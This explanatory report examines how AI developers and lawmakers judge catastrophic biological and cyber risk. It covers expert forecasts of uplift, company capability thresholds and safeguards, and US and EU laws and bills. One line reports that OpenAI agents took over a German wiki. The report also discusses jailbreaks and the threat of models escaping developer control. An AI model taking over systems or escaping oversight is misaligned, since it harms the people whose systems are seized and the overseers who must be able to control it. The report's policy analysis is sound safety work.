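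The results in italics come from 100,000 random simulations, so they don't exactly equal the products of the central values. Each simulation draws a value for every part from its range and multiplies them. Multiplying all the low ends would give 10 deaths a year, and multiplying all the high ends would give 320,000. The simulated range is much narrower because a high draw for one part is usually multiplied by ordinary draws for the others.

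That narrowing is justified only if the errors are independent. An expert who underestimates how hard the work is may set several estimates too high at once, just as one fire can disable two pumps. The true uncertainty would then be wider than the simulated range, which was part of the problem with the Reactor Safety Study.

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and helped them plan an attack. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year (range 0.15% to 12.75%), because trained biologists already accounted for much of the original risk. Expected deaths rose to 14,000 a year. Models from mid-2025 probably did not provide this much help. The Active Site trial's interval excluded a gain of ten percentage points on easier tasks, though its participants had less time.

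The ranges with and without AI overlap heavily, but the sevenfold increase may be more reliable than either total. Both totals depend on the same guesses about how deadly an epidemic would be, and those guesses cancel out when one total is divided by the other. The increase still depends on other guesses, such as Righetti's assumption that twice as many capable graduates would attempt an attack if AI made success more likely.

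Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's figures, but they had read his draft first and may have anchored on it. Some individual ranges didn't overlap. Answers on whether a known virus could start an epidemic fell into two camps, so almost none of the respondents held a view near the median.

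### SaferAI's cyber model

Cyber panels have more to work with. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, they can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws, while biological panels have to reason about attacks that never happened. SaferAI's model covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and calculates the loss from each as

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

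The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, from getting into the network to doing the damage, because an attacker has to complete them all. Experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve a particular task from one of two public hacking tests. This required 50 estimates per expert for a single scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, so human experts did only that one. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

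Even the figures for attacks without AI require a lot of judgement, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The estimate of how many criminal groups carry out this type of ransomware attack starts with about 700 criminal affiliates and applies a series of assumed shares, such as the proportion that attack companies of this size. The result is ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

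With the AI of late 2025, the model's expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect these decreases are partly an artefact. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removes rare, very large losses and so lowers the average.

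In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% lower give a result that is 97% lower. In places, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts made odd errors too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

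AI forecasters have improved since then. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems now probably match the best human forecasters on a general set of questions. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that such comparisons haven't covered the technical questions that matter most here, and that it is unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift for one step of a cyberattack. AI systems that match superforecasters may therefore be unable to give useful estimates either.

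GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a smaller elicitation about self-spreading malicious programs. The median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that the relevant AI ability was widely available. Like the epidemic studies, this one gives a ratio that depends on a stated condition and comes from a small group of people.

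### Does a poor record on AI progress matter?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

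Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasts look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for one hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, one of the two hacking tests in SaferAI's model, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Forecasters who expect dangerous abilities too late don't necessarily underestimate the danger. They can underestimate what models can do but predict the effects correctly, or even overestimate them. FRI's forecasters expected AI to do well on the virology test later than it did, then greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

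Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would not show that someone can judge the risk of rare disasters. New test scores arrive every few months, so forecasters of AI progress can learn from their mistakes, but forecasts of rare events get almost no feedback. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate, even though the higher one is five times as large. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons over the next five years, a forecast that no single outcome could have proved right or wrong.

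Researchers can at least check whether estimates are consistent with each other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel gave each of 18 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" included losses above $100 billion, a far lower threshold than 100,000 deaths. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The risks surely overlap, but anyone who finds 85% absurd must think either that they overlap a great deal or that the individual estimates are too high.

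### The case for asking anyway

Defenders of elicitation mostly accept these limits. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and specialists forecast catastrophes, debated their forecasts and revised them. It treats the results as probably the best estimates available, while acknowledging that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially.

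Murray and colleagues argue that some alternatives to expert judgement are impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI, and a trial can test only models that already exist. An expert can at least say what a more capable model would change. They also argue that a published number lets a critic identify the exact assumption to dispute, which is hard to do when a risk is only described as "significant". Righetti's chain makes such an assumption easy to find, because there is decent data on the number of trained people and the severity of past epidemics but very little on the share of people who would attempt an attack.

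Developers also rely on expert judgement when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, usually without publishing a probability. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the risk to be acceptable, even if it gives no number. It may not need a precise figure to make that decision. If AI reaches the level Righetti describes, his model implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, and his reviewers' medians imply about 6,000. A safeguard that is justified at 6,000 is also justified at 12,000, so the company needn't settle which estimate is right. But if a safeguard is justified only at 12,000, the decision depends on a difference that no available evidence can resolve.

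## How do capability thresholds turn results into decisions?

A company that can't measure a risk precisely still has to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The large AI developers use capability thresholds to decide, each paired with tests that should warn of the dangerous ability. Writing the rule down early makes it harder to weaken later, when the company has a finished model to sell.

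No test directly measures what people could do with a model, so someone at the company has to judge from the scores, trials and expert opinions whether the model has reached a threshold. This judgement has become more important since 2025, because the strongest models now pass many of the tests.

### The thresholds of three developers

The table gives thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

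| Developer and date | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower (CB-1): the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons. Higher (CB-2): it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | None in this policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: it can create "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems by itself |
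| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

(A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

Anthropic's footnotes make CB-2 more specific. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace experts who number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so applying them requires estimating how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, which expert panels disagree about most.

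Anthropic and OpenAI also fix a date for the comparison. CB-2 compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the previous one, and small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single release looking like a big change.

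OpenAI won't release a model that reaches its High capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

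Anthropic tests and restricts cyber abilities, although its main policy sets no threshold for them. For Claude Opus 5.5, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for their legal duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

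### Claude Opus 4 and the 2025 precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which it grouped into "AI Safety Levels". Earlier models had needed only the second level, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon.

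*System card*, a summary of Opus 4's weapons tests, lists trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and several other tests. No single result was decisive. In the planning trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, well below the fivefold increase that Anthropic had set as its danger threshold.

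Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway, because it could no longer rule out the ability as it had for earlier models. Since October 2024, its policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic couldn't make that case from a middling result in one trial and rising scores elsewhere.

ASL-3 combined restrictions on use with protection against theft. Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous biology and block any that contain it. It let trusted users apply for exemptions, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and tightened security around the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it.

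Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic eased one of the requirements just before it had to meet them.

### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

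The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe, which in these cases is the company, so inconclusive evidence is enough to require safeguards.

Almost nothing can be ruled out completely, and Anthropic's policy gives no probability below which an ability counts as ruled out. A cautious company might require a probability below 1% that the model has the ability, while a less cautious one might accept 20%, and both could say they had ruled it out.

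On 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

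A company can also assume that a model has a dangerous capability before testing it. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI decided in late 2025 to plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Its best model's score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. With progress that fast, a model's successor may fail the next round of safety tests even if the model itself passed.

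One drawback of precaution is that nobody may ever find out whether it was necessary. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still described its models as "conservatively" treated as having CB-1 ability, and said it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It also said it may spend less time on this question once the safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of its staff's time, but it leaves regulators and other developers without an answer they could use.

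Safeguards also burden legitimate biologists by blocking harmless requests. In August 2026, to reduce these false alarms, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If such a large cut added little risk, the earlier safeguards were much broader than necessary. The threshold determined when Anthropic should add safeguards, but not how strict they should be.

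### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's decisions about biology mostly concerned CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treated the model as having CB-1 ability but not CB-2. The argument relied heavily on an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

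The evidence for those weaknesses came mainly from red-teaming. Experts used Mythos 5.1 to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave it a median of 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, and that it made errors of scale and presented guesses as established figures. People who knew the subject caught these mistakes more often than people who didn't.

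Another exercise was less reassuring. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell specialist teams from non-specialist ones, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

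This result counts towards the CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing scarce expertise. It doesn't meet the threshold because replacing an ordinary specialist is not the same as replacing one of a few hundred world-leading experts, and because a written plan is far from a finished product. Five teams are also too few to establish much either way.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

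The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model to work on two planning problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

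Assuming an eight-hour working day, doing 15 days' work in 16 hours is more than seven times faster. Time saved isn't the CB-2 criterion, though. A team that quickly produces an infeasible plan still needs the specialist, so the low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision more than the speed counts against it. That support is weaker than it looks, because teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model. Those problems may have caused some of the poor results, and a determined group could fix the software.

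Mowshowitz agreed that this model had probably not crossed the threshold, but he complained that Anthropic hadn't said what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

### What happens when the tests run out

A low score on a basic test could once settle such questions, but high scores require more judgement. *Section 2*, the online summary of the risk tests for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model reached the top of many concrete tests in early 2026. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but this depended on judgement calls. Its February 2026 policy also put less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

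Mowshowitz describes the current process more bluntly: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks it usually leads to good decisions. He made a similar complaint earlier in the year in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for a stronger model.

Expert judgement isn't necessarily worse than a test score, since someone who works with a model for days can notice that it invents figures, which a multiple-choice exam may never reveal. But a few experts' opinions are hard to check or repeat. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR agreed with the outcome but thought it might have depended on the judgement of fewer than ten experts. One of the three chemists gave the model 0, so replacing a single person could considerably change the overall assessment.

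MCNAIR also questioned one of the few automated tests still hard enough to be useful, in which Anthropic compares models with 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. It estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. If so, the model may have scored low only because its budget was too small. Running the test with larger budgets and publishing how the score changes would be a fairly cheap remedy.

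Comparing new models with earlier ones creates a further problem. CB-2 refers to the AI of 2023, but Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 was that it differed little from Mythos 5.1, and its case for Mythos 5.1 was partly that it had improved only modestly on Mythos 5. Each comparison may be sound, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had already called it much less clear that Mythos 5 was below the threshold than it had been for earlier models. The series of modest differences therefore starts close to the threshold.

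### Companies that grade themselves

Critics object that the company with the most to gain from a release writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides the result. Outside evaluators take part, but they often study questions other than whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the company's external evaluators. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and studied whether the model would speed up AI research. METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found no sign that an independent party had assessed the biological risk using Anthropic's private evidence.

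Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a version with few redactions. The policy requires this review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a model has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Crossing CB-2 alone would not require it. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

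In the companies' defence, they know their models best and can act at once, and they have sometimes decided against their own commercial interest. Anthropic applied ASL-3 even though its trial result was below the danger mark, and OpenAI interrupted its work on Astra. These cases show that self-assessment can restrain a company, but not that it would if the company had much more to lose. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

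### Thresholds that change

A developer can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026. In the February version, the biggest break from earlier policy, the company stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

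The change left some fixed commitments in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do.

The revision of 26 May matters more for Mythos 5.2 because it changed CB-2 itself. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview tests, a model previously met CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use novel weapons. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification.

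Two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This is close to the wording of the old threshold, though that threshold also required help with creating and deploying the weapon. Mythos 5 might not have met either version. But the old standard of "significant help" is lower than the new one of replacing a world-leading expert, so the change seems to be more than a clarification.

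Some revision of thresholds is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would matter or how to test for them. A developer that could never correct a bad threshold would eventually have to ignore it. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes, so outsiders can compare the versions. A stronger safeguard would be to judge any model already in testing against both the old and new wording and publish both results.

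A numerical threshold also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below it. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. But faster research doesn't translate directly into faster progress, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed.

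### A jump that the tests miss

Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. Models have so far failed at CB-2 tasks in familiar ways, with poor judgement and few new ideas. Somebody may overcome these failures, perhaps with better tools or by organising several models differently. The ability could then arrive all at once, possibly after release, although he thinks it unlikely that the modest improvement in Mythos 5.2 was enough to cause this.

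Developers mainly reply that they test repeatedly. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and looks at both the trend and the final result. OpenAI's August announcement shows that tests can detect a large advance before release, at least in cybersecurity. But in biology, the human exercises are too expensive to repeat whenever somebody builds a better tool.

A wider margin between tested models and a threshold would help. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin, measured in the computing power used for training. The company dropped the fixed number in 2024, saying that the science wasn't mature enough to predict how large a margin it needed. That uncertainty is a fair reason to doubt the sixfold figure, but it is also a reason to keep some margin.

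Anthropic has built part of that margin into its safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5 and 5.1 were below CB-2 but restricted their use in sensitive biological research anyway, and Opus 5.5 has the same safeguards. This is already much of what Anthropic promises in its policy to do at CB-2, so if a model reached CB-2 unnoticed, the public version would still have safeguards, though the weights might be exposed to theft. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand capable state hackers, but it has not committed to reaching that level on its own.

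## What proof do AI laws and bills ask for?

No AI law yet makes a developer prove that its model is safe. The European Union comes closest, by requiring developers to assess the risks of their strongest models and defend that assessment to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it. Two proposals for a US federal law would also let the government stop a dangerous model, but only one would require officials to convince a judge first.

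### The EU puts the burden on the developer

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety that could spread widely. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. The Act sets no number of deaths or amount of damage that would make a risk unacceptable.

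A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that its own approach is adequate. The Code's safety and security chapter covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For each, the company defines measurable tiers of risk in advance, usually based on what a model can do. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in its tests. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

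The company still chooses its own limits, as it does with its capability thresholds, but it has to explain them to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model. The Code also calls for rigorous tests with proper capability elicitation, and normally for independent outside evaluators. A company can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

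The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require new safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. The company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. Showing that a concern is substantiated is much easier than showing that a catastrophe is probable, so this standard suits hazards with only indirect evidence.

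GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, if one company tests biologists and another tests novices, the EU's AI Office can't tell from their uplift figures which model is more dangerous. GovAI also found that evaluations cover "trusted access" programmes, in which approved users get a model with fewer restrictions, less thoroughly. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a specified response for each capability threshold.

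### Three state laws with nearly the same definition

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, signed that July, follow the model of SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the California and New York laws. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

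SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come from one of three things:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
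- the model escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which is roughly the baseline of an uplift study. A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The cyber clause covers only attacks by a model acting largely alone, so it seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model through each step.

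SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, tests its models and reduces risk, and to follow it. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It doesn't have to show that a catastrophic risk is low. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they wrongly claimed that a model was safe.

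If the state suspects a violation, its attorney general has to bring a case and prove it. Private citizens can't sue under any of the three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The attorney general would usually have to prove only that the company broke a promise or missed a deadline, which is far easier than proving what a terrorist could do with a model.

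California's SB 53 lets a company promise very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by publishing a cursory framework written in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks New York's financial regulator could use its limited rule-making power to ask for more, but he doubts that a state agency can closely supervise software companies on the other side of the country.

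Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. This helps explain why no American law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Reports are due within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

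From January 2028, Illinois will require developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks compliance, so a company with weak safety standards could pass by meeting them. The only requirements for auditors are "demonstrated competence" and accepted auditing practice, and the company pays them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients the least trouble.

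### What the public doesn't see

Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois will also let companies redact the audits they publish, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

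Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but the same exceptions could hide a poor test. Regulators see somewhat more than the public. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). California has a similar rule. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries give regulators much less information than the test results would.

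### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by having outsiders judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. Its definition of catastrophic risk is mostly the same as California's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that isn't publicly available. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt.

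The most demanding duties apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the company and the department on whether the company's safety measures achieve "acceptable" mitigation. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

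In symbols, the model passes if

chance of benefits × size of benefits > chance of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Nobody can measure the right-hand side, the risk, as the expert forecasts show. Suppose a single model caused the whole increase in Righetti's scenario for GovAI, about 12,000 expected deaths a year by his estimate and 6,000 by his reviewers'. At $10 million per life, the risk is $120 billion a year by his estimate and $60 billion by theirs. A model with annual benefits of $90 billion would fail the test with his estimate and pass with theirs. The bill sets no method for the calculation. Each IVO proposes its own when it applies for a licence, so two IVOs could reach different answers from the same evidence.

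The definition also compares totals, so a model with benefits of $200 billion would pass on either estimate, even if the company had refused a $1 billion safeguard that would have halved the risk. A verifier could still recommend the safeguard, but under a literal reading the company's mitigation would already be acceptable. A rule that required every safeguard worth its cost would avoid this problem.

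Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill's flexibility because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. He expects competition to reward good verifiers, whereas Bullock expects competition among Illinois's auditors to reward lenient ones. The main reason to be more hopeful about the federal version is that the department could revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it found the problem and the company ignored its advice. But companies would still choose their own IVO.

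It's less clear what happens when a company rejects its IVO's advice. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the required reports, but apparently none for continuing with inadequate safeguards. Bullock criticised a similar gap in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The company would have to publish a summary of the findings, which might embarrass it into acting. Otherwise, the government's main remedy is an emergency order, which requires an imminent risk.

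King also points out that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that the department may raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let somebody train an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations than that, the bill wouldn't apply to it, however alarming its test results were.

The FRONTIER Act handles secrecy better than the state laws. It also lets a company withhold its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public, but the department receives an unredacted copy of the developer's own reports and can ask for the full IVO report. The department can also decide whether a company removed too much from the public version of an IVO report.

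### How the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard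 than "more likely than not".

The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides the hearing. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The company can't challenge the evidence in court until the final order is issued, although it can raise constitutional objections earlier. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., may overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If competent experts disagree and the Secretary reasonably sides with one group, the order will probably stand, even if the judge would have sided with the other.

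### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and would have to ask a federal court to block it. The figures are again 50 people and $1 billion, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

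Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under Anthropic's bill the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. If the experts were evenly divided, the government would probably lose under this bill but would probably win under the FRONTIER Act.

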